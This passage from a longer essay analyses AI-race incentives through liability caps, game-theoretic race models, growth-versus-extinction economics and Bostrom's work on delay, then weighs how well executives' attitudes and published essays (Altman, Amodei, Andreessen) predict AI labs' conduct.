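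This simple calculation assumes that the actor must build now or never, knows the risk exactly, and can only end in success or catastrophe. It also assumes that the actor's restraint cannot persuade the rival to hold back, and that V and p are independent. In reality, the AI most able to transform the world is probably also the most dangerous. Real people can also differ from the starting case in all their numbers at once, so we cannot tell which differences led them to build just from the fact that they did.

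### Capped losses

The corporate actor's zero covers both bankruptcy and human extinction, which are equal losses on the firm's books but very different outcomes for people. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Friedman argues that AI firms are judgment-proof, so their liability effectively stops at what they can pay and their victims absorb the rest.

Suppose a firm worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its listing, considers a project with a 99% chance of earning $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $16 trillion, Friedman's figure for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The expected profit is $99 billion and the expected damage is $160 billion, so society should not want the project. But the firm can lose no more than the $2 trillion it is worth, so its shareholders expect to lose only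 $20 billion from a catastrophe, which leaves them an expected net gain of $79 billion.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made the same point on AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). An accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and leave most of the damage uncompensated. After an extinction, nobody could sue. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem.

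The argument explains indifference only to very large harms. A firm pays in full for damage it can afford, so the cap gives it no reason to be careless about ordinary accidents. Executives and shareholders would also die in an extinction, which matters to them even if the firm's accounts never record it. If the argument is right, a firm close to bankruptcy should take bigger gambles than a rich firm whose leaders hold the same beliefs, because it has little left to lose.

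Friedman would make the other frontier firms pay whatever the firm responsible for the harm could not, with riskier firms paying more. Trout would have the government insure developers and charge them fees based on their estimated risk. Either scheme would change a corporate actor's decision, but a utopian who expects to save the world would have much less reason to care about the cost.

### Racing to the precipice

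The example so far is about whether an actor builds AI at all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that several teams are already building it and models how careful each will be.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions, so when μ is small, a team can win the race by skipping a few.

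Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The three authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level s and one lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

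s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

In the second case each team knows only its own capability, x. Its safety level is then x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and the weaker a team is, the more risk it takes.

In the third case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the key quantity is the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its expected value would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it loses. The leader can raise its safety without being undercut until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e, or up to complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

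The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ is 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does making skill more important. More teams usually increase it, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to beat many rivals. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, and learning about them makes the race more dangerous. A close race is especially worrying when teams know each other's capabilities, since a leader with a tiny advantage can take hardly any precautions without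 losing the lead.

Ideology affects the race models through enmity. A utopian who thinks only careful people can be trusted with AGI has high enmity towards everyone else, as does a nationalist who fears a Chinese victory. A company that would go bankrupt if a competitor won also has high enmity, even if it has no ideology. Google has a financial reason for lower enmity towards Anthropic because it owns part of the company. High enmity is therefore evidence of an ideological profile only if an observer can rule out the commercial explanation.

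The model also implies, oddly, that an accelerationist who wants progress and doesn't care who makes it should take more precautions than a utopian who distrusts all their rivals, because the accelerationist has low enmity. Real accelerationists may still take fewer because they think the danger is small. The model cannot represent that disagreement because it assumes all teams agree on how safety affects the risk. It also gives teams no option to drop out and assigns no value to reaching AGI sooner.

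### Whether danger restrains a racer

Later models disagree about whether greater danger makes racers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of the disaster has no effect on whether an actor waits or deploys, because the same catastrophic term appears in every player's payoff and cancels out.

Such a cancellation occurs in a version of the decision example where the rival is certain to build if the actor does not, and both have the same probability p of causing a catastrophe. The actor then compares (1 − p) times the value of its own success with (1 − p) times the value of the rival's. Because both values are multiplied by 1 − p, the actor builds whenever it prefers its own success, whether the risk is 1% or 90%.

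The danger matters again if an actor's choice affects how much of it that actor faces. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which the risk falls only on the player who develops unsafely. When players must commit to being always safe or always unsafe, both are unsafe in equilibrium if the maximum risk is below about 52%, and both are safe if it is above about 92%. Between those figures either outcome is stable, and which one they reach depends on what each player expects the other to do.

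*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed continuously, where a disaster ends both firms' profits. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research. In this model, a greater hazard does favour slowing down, as do faster safety progress and more patience about future profits. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can advance their technology.

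An actor can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still race if it thinks its own restraint would not make the catastrophe less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In that case, their estimate of the danger would be a poor predictor of their behaviour.

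### Growth against extinction

Race models generally take the value of success as given. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out what that value should be for humanity as a whole, without rivals. He starts with an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g per year and brings a risk δ per year of killing everyone. In this model, people should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, has risen to g/δ.

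Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly 6 times the yearly consumption of about $40,000 per person. This ratio rises as people get richer, because further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly existential risk, people should stop using it when the ratio reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on,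 because g/δ is 5 and a year of life is already worth more than that. Jones says both risk figures are made up.

In a second version, people take the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. "Longer lives" means AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
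|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, the results for 10% growth and infinite consumption differ little because, when γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make life. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, that ceiling is only a sixth higher than the level Americans enjoy now. In the terms of the opening example, unlimited wealth could raise V to at most about 1.17. A utopian whose V is 3 must therefore expect benefits from something other than higher consumption.

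Longer life raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units because both concern the chance of staying alive. A lab leader's promise of abundance therefore justifies much less risk than a promise to cure diseases, at least if people are as risk-averse as the lower rows assume.

Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would find extinction worse and would therefore accept less risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses and later corrected an error in the code. After the correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

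### Bostrom on delay

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, has studied delay twice, with very different results. His "Astronomical Waste" (2003) starts from the utopian premise that advanced technology could support enormous numbers of good lives, so every year of delay wastes some of them. He nevertheless concluded that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future, while a one-percentage-point risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 10 million years.

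Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares them to a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease. They have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and he supposes that with it they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about another 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases their life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the risk that the launch kills them. This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

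People could also wait for safety research to reduce the risk, though some of them would die in the meantime. Under Bostrom's formula, the best delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait about nine years, until the risk is down to 19%. If it removes only a hundredth each year, waiting lowers the risk too little and it is best to launch immediately. If it removes nine-tenths each year, the best delay is less than two years.

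Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future usually favours a later launch, but can favour an earlier one if life after AGI would be much better. People who are old, ill or poor should generally want AGI sooner than those who are young and comfortable. He also assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. If so, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

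He warns that pauses can also go wrong, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or to the military. He worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead taking extra precautions. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, which leaves little time for them.

Häggström finds accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances, and in *Full speed ahead* he reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for it. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance.

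Bostrom's two papers both express hope for a transformed world but differ over whose lives count. This arguably makes them two ideologies, in which case the utopian profile covers both and is too broad to predict how fast someone wants to develop AI. Binder (2021) found a similar divide in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In that model, it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

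Jones provides a better test, because the moral theory stays the same and only the assumption about whether AI extends lives changes. In the case of infinite consumption with a γ of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend lives, since there is more future to lose. If AI does extend lives, the same change raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would live longer too. Concern for the long-term future can therefore justify accepting either very little risk or a great deal, depending on whether AI extends lives.

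### The case against racing

Racers can accept nearly all of this and reply that they do not have the choice it describes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states their problem formally. An actor that pauses alone to improve safety becomes less secure if its opponent continues, so competition pushes everyone towards minimum safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this reasoning is based on the wrong payoffs. They start from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and change its payoffs in three steps.

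The first step lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several separate catastrophes more likely. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its makers intend, its makers could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war to stop them. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Racing would still be each side's best choice, since racing alone (4) beats mutual restraint (3), and mutual racing (1) beats holding back alone (0).

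The second step lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain decisive power. Gaining it might require AI many generations ahead of everyone else's, and rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centres. If AI improved itself fast enough to produce such a lead, its makers would also be more likely to lose control of it. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, so a side no longer does better by racing when the other holds back.

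The third step raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperating on safety. The game is now a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if the other holds back and by racing if the other races.

Actors who race reply that the other side is racing. Under the final payoffs, an actor facing a determined racer gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if the opponent is certain to race regardless. They argue that nobody can be certain of this, and that racing gives the opponent a reason to race too. Countries could also inspect one another's projects and punish cheating with sanctions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

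Taken literally, the final payoffs favour holding back if the chance that the other side will race is below two-thirds. The exact threshold means little, because the payoffs only rank the outcomes, but the two camps do disagree about how likely the other side is to race. The racer thinks the probability is high and that nothing they do will change it, as Musk said of robots and superintelligence. The critics think it is lower and that the racer's own conduct raises it.

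Their evidence concerned countries more than companies. In 2025 they pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between labs and countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. A company can agree with all of that and still have reason to hurry, because it could lose its customers and investors to a faster competitor, whether or not it believes that the winner will rule the world.

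## How well beliefs predict conduct: experiments and studies of executives

Race models assume that actors act on their beliefs and values. Psychologists have tested this assumption on ordinary people since the 1930s, and management researchers have tested it on chief executives. Their results give a base rate for ideological profiles, which is how well a reader should expect them to predict behaviour before looking at a particular case.

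### Attitudes and behaviour

In early tests, stated attitudes predicted conduct poorly. In a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and nearly every hotel and restaurant served them courteously. When he later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, almost all that replied said no. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues mention the objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the front desk. Company statements have the same weakness, since the people who write a lab's safety policy may not be those who decide when to release a model.

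In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the research and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. A correlation of 0 means that attitudes do not help predict behaviour, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Wicker doubted that stable attitudes existed.

Later reviews found stronger links between attitudes and behaviour. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) combined 797 studies and estimated a correlation of 0.41 for behaviour of average difficulty under average social pressure. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) found a correlation of 0.52 across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants.

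Suppose a forecaster knows only whether someone's attitude is above or below average, and guesses that their behaviour will be on the same side. The table uses these figures to show how often the guess would be right if attitudes and behaviour both followed a bell curve.

| Finding | Correlation | Right guesses in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No relation | 0 | 50 |
| Wicker's usual upper limit | 0.30 | 60 |
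| Kraus | 0.38 | 62 |
| Wallace and colleagues | 0.41 | 63 |
| Glasman and Albarracín | 0.52 | 67 |

Given Kraus's correlation, a forecaster who made one such guess about each of five lab leaders would be right about three on average, compared with two or three by tossing a coin.

Glasman and Albarracín's higher figure comes from conditions that made behaviour easier to predict. They included only attitudes that people had just formed towards something unfamiliar, such as a puzzle or a proposed university exam. Most participants were college students in laboratories, and the researchers measured behaviour within about two weeks, often immediately. An AI executive may face the relevant decision years after giving an opinion.

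In their review, Glasman and Albarracín found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were stable and easy to recall. Direct experience and frequent repetition made attitudes easier to recall, while confidence and one-sided information made them more stable. Kraus, in another review, found higher correlations between attitudes and behaviour among non-students and in studies that relied on self-reported behaviour.

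Lab leaders meet several of these conditions, since they have worked on AI for years and often repeat their opinions. But Wallace and colleagues found that social pressure and difficulty weaken the link between belief and conduct, and a lab leader who wants to slow down faces considerable amounts of both. A reasonable starting guess is a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5, at which a profile would predict conduct wrongly in 33 to 40 cases out of 100.

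Profiles should predict patterns of behaviour better than they predict single acts. In a 1974 study that Ajzen and colleagues describe, general attitudes towards religion predicted any one religious behaviour poorly, but they correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a total across 100 behaviours. Two people who like their church equally may show it differently, one by giving money and the other by organising a picnic. A utopian profile should predict a lab's decisions over several years better than it predicts whether the lab will release a particular model in March.

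Predicting a single act requires knowing the person's attitude to that act. One study measured attitudes to using birth control and found a median correlation of 0.68 with contraceptive use. Another measured general attitudes to the church and found a median correlation of 0.19 with acts such as attending and donating. A lab leader's views on releasing a model that has failed a safety test would therefore predict that decision better than the leader's views on progress.

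Having a personal stake also strengthens the link between attitudes and actions. In a 1982 study by Sivacek and Crano, students gave their opinions of a proposed graduation exam and then had the chance to sign a petition or volunteer against it. Attitudes correlated with single actions at 0.24 to 0.42 among the students with the least at stake, and at 0.60 to 0.74 among those with the most. Attitudes may also predict the conduct of people who own billions of dollars of AI shares better than that of people with little at stake. However, interest may explain some of the apparent influence of attitude, because the students who would have to sit the exam had a selfish reason to oppose it.

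Stated intentions are a weak substitute for behaviour. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.565 between people's attitudes and their intentions to save energy, but only 0.312 between their attitudes and the energy saving they reported. The average correlation between attitudes and observed behaviour was similar, at 0.338, but so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or twice as high.

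### Inferring attitudes from assigned essays

The researchers in these studies could ask people about their attitudes, but anyone profiling AI leaders usually has to infer a leader's attitudes from speeches and essays, which readers tend to trust too much.

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. They told some students that the writer had chosen a side freely, and others that the exam question had dictated it. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

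When writers could choose their side, readers gave the pro-Castro writer an average of 59.6 and the anti-Castro writer 17.4. When the exam question dictated the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. The gap halved, but it would have disappeared if readers had fully discounted the assigned essays.

Jones and Harris wondered whether the readers had failed to realise that the positions were assigned, so they ran a second experiment with 97 students and a debating speech. These readers knew that the assigned speakers had very little choice, but they still inferred different attitudes depending on which side the speaker argued. This difference remained even among readers who had just had to write an assigned speech themselves.

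In the third experiment, students heard a recorded speech about racial segregation and rated the speaker's attitude from 15, strongly in favour, to 105, strongly against. When a speaker from New Jersey opposed segregation, as the students expected, his average rating was about the same whether he had chosen his side (90.1) or not (89.5). When he defended segregation, his average was 59.7 if he had been told to and 37.7 if he had chosen to. People therefore learn most about someone's attitudes from an unexpected opinion, freely expressed. The pattern was less clear for a speaker from Georgia, perhaps because the students had no firm expectation of a southern student's views.

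The readers' mistake was partly reasonable, because even the assigned writers had some choice of arguments and could have refused the task. But according to *Possible Explanations*, a Carleton College teaching page, psychologists replicated the effect for more than 30 years, though mostly with American students.

Audiences partly dictate what a chief executive writes in an essay. Investors and recruits want to hear that the company's technology will transform the world, and legislators want to hear that its makers take the dangers seriously. Readers who know this will probably still infer the executive's beliefs too directly from the essay, and researchers who code AI leaders' texts for ideology may do the same.

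Readers may also attribute their own opinions to a writer whose views are unclear. In the second experiment, among seven students who read an assigned pro-Castro speech without first writing one, the correlation between their own attitude and the one they attributed to the speaker was 0.93. Seven people are far too few to establish a general pattern, and the third experiment only partly supported the finding. If the pattern does hold, an admirer and a critic of a lab could read the same ambiguous essay and each find confirmation in it.

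### Chief executives and their firms

To predict a company's conduct, a chief executive's attitudes also have to influence the whole company. Upper echelons theory, which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason set out in 1984, holds that a firm's strategy partly reflects its executives' experience, values and personality. Executives face more information than they can absorb, so these traits affect what they notice and how they interpret it.

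In 1987 Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein added that executives matter only as far as they have discretion, the freedom to act on their own preferences. Discretion tends to be high in volatile industries where nobody knows which strategy will work, such as information technology. Frontier AI is such an industry, but training a model costs so much that a lab also depends on its investors and chip suppliers, which reduces its leader's discretion.

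Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, tested the theory on 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They could not give the executives personality tests, so they measured narcissism by how prominent each one's photograph was in the annual report, how prominently press releases featured them, how much they used words such as "I" and "me" in interviews, and how much they were paid relative to the second-highest-paid executive. Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. They had bigger wins and bigger losses, but on average they performed no better or worse than the others.

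These measures are debatable. High relative pay may indicate power rather than vanity, and a communications department may choose the photograph. Junge and colleagues (2024) revisited the measurement problem 17 years later in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*. If the original finding is right, narcissism is a rival explanation to the accelerationist profile, because a narcissist with no theory of progress might also make huge, fast bets on AI.

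*Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013), a study of 249 chief executives, is the nearest test of ideology itself. It used ten years of political donations, made before each executive took the job, to measure how liberal or conservative they were. It then compared this with the firm's later record on corporate social responsibility, which covers matters such as the environment and the treatment of employees. Firms with liberal leaders improved more, and the difference was larger where the chief executive had more power.

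When profits fell, liberal chief executives were more likely to keep their social programmes, while conservatives tended to cut them. Chin and colleagues call the conservatives "fair weather supporters" (reprinted in Social Science Space, 2013). In good years both kinds of leader can afford the same programmes, so the difference in their values is harder to see. An AI lab's safety spending during a boom is therefore weaker evidence of its leaders' convictions than the spending it keeps when money is short.

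Later studies give mixed support. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility (2019)* covers 751 American chief executives and again links liberal leaders to more responsible conduct. Li, Tosun and Eshraghi built an index of the values of chief executives at large American companies in the S&P 500. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, a sizeable difference between two executives, went with a rise of only about 2% in the company's environmental, social and governance score. Petrenko and colleagues found in 2016 that chief executives' politics did not predict their firms' social responsibility.

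Employees' politics may also explain a firm's conduct. Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick, in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, measured the politics of whole workforces from donations by employees of Fortune 500 companies. The workforce's leanings also predicted social responsibility, with an apparently stronger effect in firms that relied heavily on skilled people. AI labs rely on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, so a profile of the chief executive alone may credit the leader's beliefs for conduct that the staff would have imposed anyway.

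Directors can also restrain a leader, especially if they have their own money at stake. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Conservative CEOs Pursue Riskier International Deals Than Liberals Do* is an interview with a researcher who studied how American firms expand abroad. Liberal chief executives tended to prefer alliances to acquisitions, which are riskier. But when independent directors owned a lot of stock, the odds that a strongly liberal chief executive would choose an alliance fell by about 30%. Whether the chief executive also chaired the board made no difference.

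These studies all have trouble separating a leader's influence from the process that put the leader in charge. Chin and colleagues measured ideology from donations that executives made before taking the job, so the job could not have caused the donations. But a board that already wanted more social programmes might have picked a liberal to run them, much as Leahy thinks the race selects for lab leaders who are comfortable with it. In *Selection or Socialization?*, Hudson (2025) criticises upper echelons research for treating ideology as something executives bring with them and overlooking how organisations produce politically motivated leaders.

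### Profiles made at a distance

Governments also profile foreign leaders whom their analysts cannot interview. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer profiled Adolf Hitler for American intelligence, using published material and interviews with people who had known him. Langer listed several ways Hitler's career might end and judged suicide the most plausible, and Hitler killed himself in 1945.

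Fifty years later, the CIA told members of Congress that Haiti's exiled president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, had received psychiatric treatment at a hospital in Montreal. Journalists checked, and the hospital had no record of him.

One success and one failure do not establish an accuracy rate, and governments keep most of these profiles secret, so outsiders cannot check how often the others were right. Even Langer's success has another explanation, because a dictator who is losing a total war has few options besides suicide. Chatterjee and Hambrick also worked at a distance, but they applied the same measures to 111 chief executives and compared the results with what the executives' companies did. Errors in their work are therefore much easier to find than errors in a profile of one person.

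### What a warning and a sacrifice are worth

Bayes's rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a lab leader who warns about AI is sincere or speaking strategically, for example to win over regulators. The observer starts with the odds that the leader is sincere and multiplies them by the probability of the evidence if the leader is sincere, divided by its probability if the leader is strategic.

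The following numbers are invented. A sincere leader has a 0.9 chance of issuing a public warning, and a strategic leader has a 0.6 chance, because warnings are useful. A warning therefore multiplies the odds that a leader is sincere by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A sincere leader has a 0.3 chance of taking a costly step, such as giving up a large contract for safety reasons, and a strategic leader has a 0.05 chance, so such a step multiplies the odds by 6.

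| Chance of sincerity at the start | After a warning | After a costly act | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 67% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| 75% | 82% | 95% | 96% |

The last column assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, but repeated warnings usually aren't. Ten independent warnings would multiply the odds by about 58. But a strategic leader who has found one warning useful will readily give nine more, so those nine may add almost no evidence.

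The absence of a sacrifice is also weak evidence. With these numbers, 70% of sincere leaders would not make one, compared with 95% of strategic leaders, so an observer who initially put the chance that a leader was sincere at 50% should lower it only to 42%.

A costly act is stronger evidence of belief when a strategic leader who did not hold the belief would be less likely to do it. The size of the sacrifice matters less here. If giving up the contract also pleased other customers, such a leader might do it with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.05. The act would then multiply the odds that the leader holds the belief by 1.5, the same as a warning.

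### A usable profile

An ideological profile has to predict a lab's conduct in advance, and do so better than the lab's market position does. Testing this requires making dated predictions from each and scoring both sets.

Forecasters can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast based on a lab's utopian profile gives an 80% chance that the lab will postpone its next major model by at least a month if the model fails a safety test, and a forecast based on its market position gives 50%. If the model fails and the lab postpones it, the profile forecast scores 0.04 and the market forecast 0.25. If the model fails and the lab releases it on time, the profile forecast scores 0.64 and the market forecast still scores 0.25.

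A single result could be luck. If a profile were right 62% of the time, as Kraus's average implies, forecasters would need about a hundred yes-or-no predictions to have a good chance of showing that it was better than random guessing. Predictions based on market position would be harder to beat. No lab leader makes a hundred major decisions in a year, so forecasters would have to combine predictions across firms and years and include smaller decisions, such as what a lab publishes, whom it hires and which customers it turns away.

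## What AI leaders publish: essays and manifestos

Most writers who profile an AI leader to predict a lab's decisions rely on what the leader has published. Essays are convenient because they are long, dated and signed. But leaders choose what to include, and readers tend to mistake an argument for a belief, as students did when they read essays on Castro. An essay is most reliable as evidence of what a leader was willing to defend in public, including which steps of the argument they supported and which they skipped.

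### Two utopian essays

Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website in September 2024. He argues that people can do more than their ancestors because they inherit better tools and institutions, and that AI is the next such inheritance. He says that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, works and improves predictably as developers give it more computing power, so superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away (3,000 days is a little over eight years). He says it will bring enormous prosperity, and concludes that the world needs far more chips and energy.

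Altman gives little support for his claim that deep learning will lead to superintelligence. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes his assurance that "we will solve the remaining problems" and points out that AI at the time still made things up, behaved unpredictably and was expensive to run. AI has improved enormously since then, which supports his forecast but not any particular explanation of why he published it.

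Altman admits in his essay that the story will not be entirely positive. But one danger he describes, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, is a shortage of computing power, which could lead to wars and make AI a tool for the rich. The remedy is to build more computing power, which OpenAI itself needs. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered about the essay's timing and noted that OpenAI had just released a new model and was raising more than $6 billion. Either a sincere utopian or a chief executive seeking investment could have written the essay, so it does not help distinguish between the two motives.

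A month later Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a longer essay about the same hoped-for future. He begins by explaining why he usually avoids the subject. AI companies that list the benefits of AI can sound like propagandists, he writes, and he dislikes leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.

He then asks how far extra intelligence would speed up different kinds of work. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and in the same way a brilliant AI would still have to wait for cells to grow or for people to change the law. He thinks extra intelligence would help a great deal in biology. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes, drives more than half of the field's progress. Small numbers of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists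 had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a much larger number of talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

He is less hopeful about politics, because AI could help autocrats as much as democrats. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, develops AI quickly and keeps key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that support it. This is a moderate form of the dominance view, and it gives utopians who worry about AI a reason to develop it quickly.

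Amodei emphasises risk because he thinks market forces will produce powerful AI and many of its benefits unless the risks "derail everything". He holds that the risks are not predetermined and that people's actions can greatly change them, so effort does the most good when spent on the risks. This argument supports working on safety, but the case for running a frontier lab requires a further premise, that a careful company at the frontier reduces the danger more than the added competition increases it. Amodei does not defend that premise in the essay, and it is the one his critics reject.

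### Andreessen, Land and effective accelerationism

Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that everything good comes from growth, which has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Since populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going for ever. He says markets then spread the gains, and cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and war, so slowing it down kills people who could have lived, which he calls "a form of murder".

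The last step works only if faster AI does not itself cause many deaths, and the manifesto does not argue that it won't. Instead, Andreessen lists "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology. He had addressed the danger four months earlier in "Why AI Will Save the World", where he wrote that AI is mathematics and code and has no desire to kill anyone. He resembles the accelerationist in the earlier decision example, who puts the risk at about 1% and would stop on learning that it was 20%. But someone who regards warnings as enemy propaganda is unlikely to accept evidence that the risk is that high.

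AI takes up only one of about 15 parts of Andreessen's manifesto. Fortune (2023) described the whole as a political-economic tract defending infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. Andreessen writes "we are not Utopians" and names Thomas More's *Utopia* among his enemies. Yet he expects physical goods to become as cheap as pencils and the population to reach 50 billion or more. These promises are hardly smaller than Altman's, but he describes an upward spiral with no destination.

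Andreessen and Amodei also draw different conclusions from the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is better than everyone else at everything gains by trading with them. Andreessen infers that a properly free market guarantees high employment whatever the level of technology, and he writes that a universal basic income would turn people into zoo animals. Amodei, whom AFP calls a doomer, accepts the principle for the near future but expects more from AI in the long run than the accelerationist Andreessen does. He expects AI to become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage no longer protects human workers, and he thinks a large basic income might be part of the answer.

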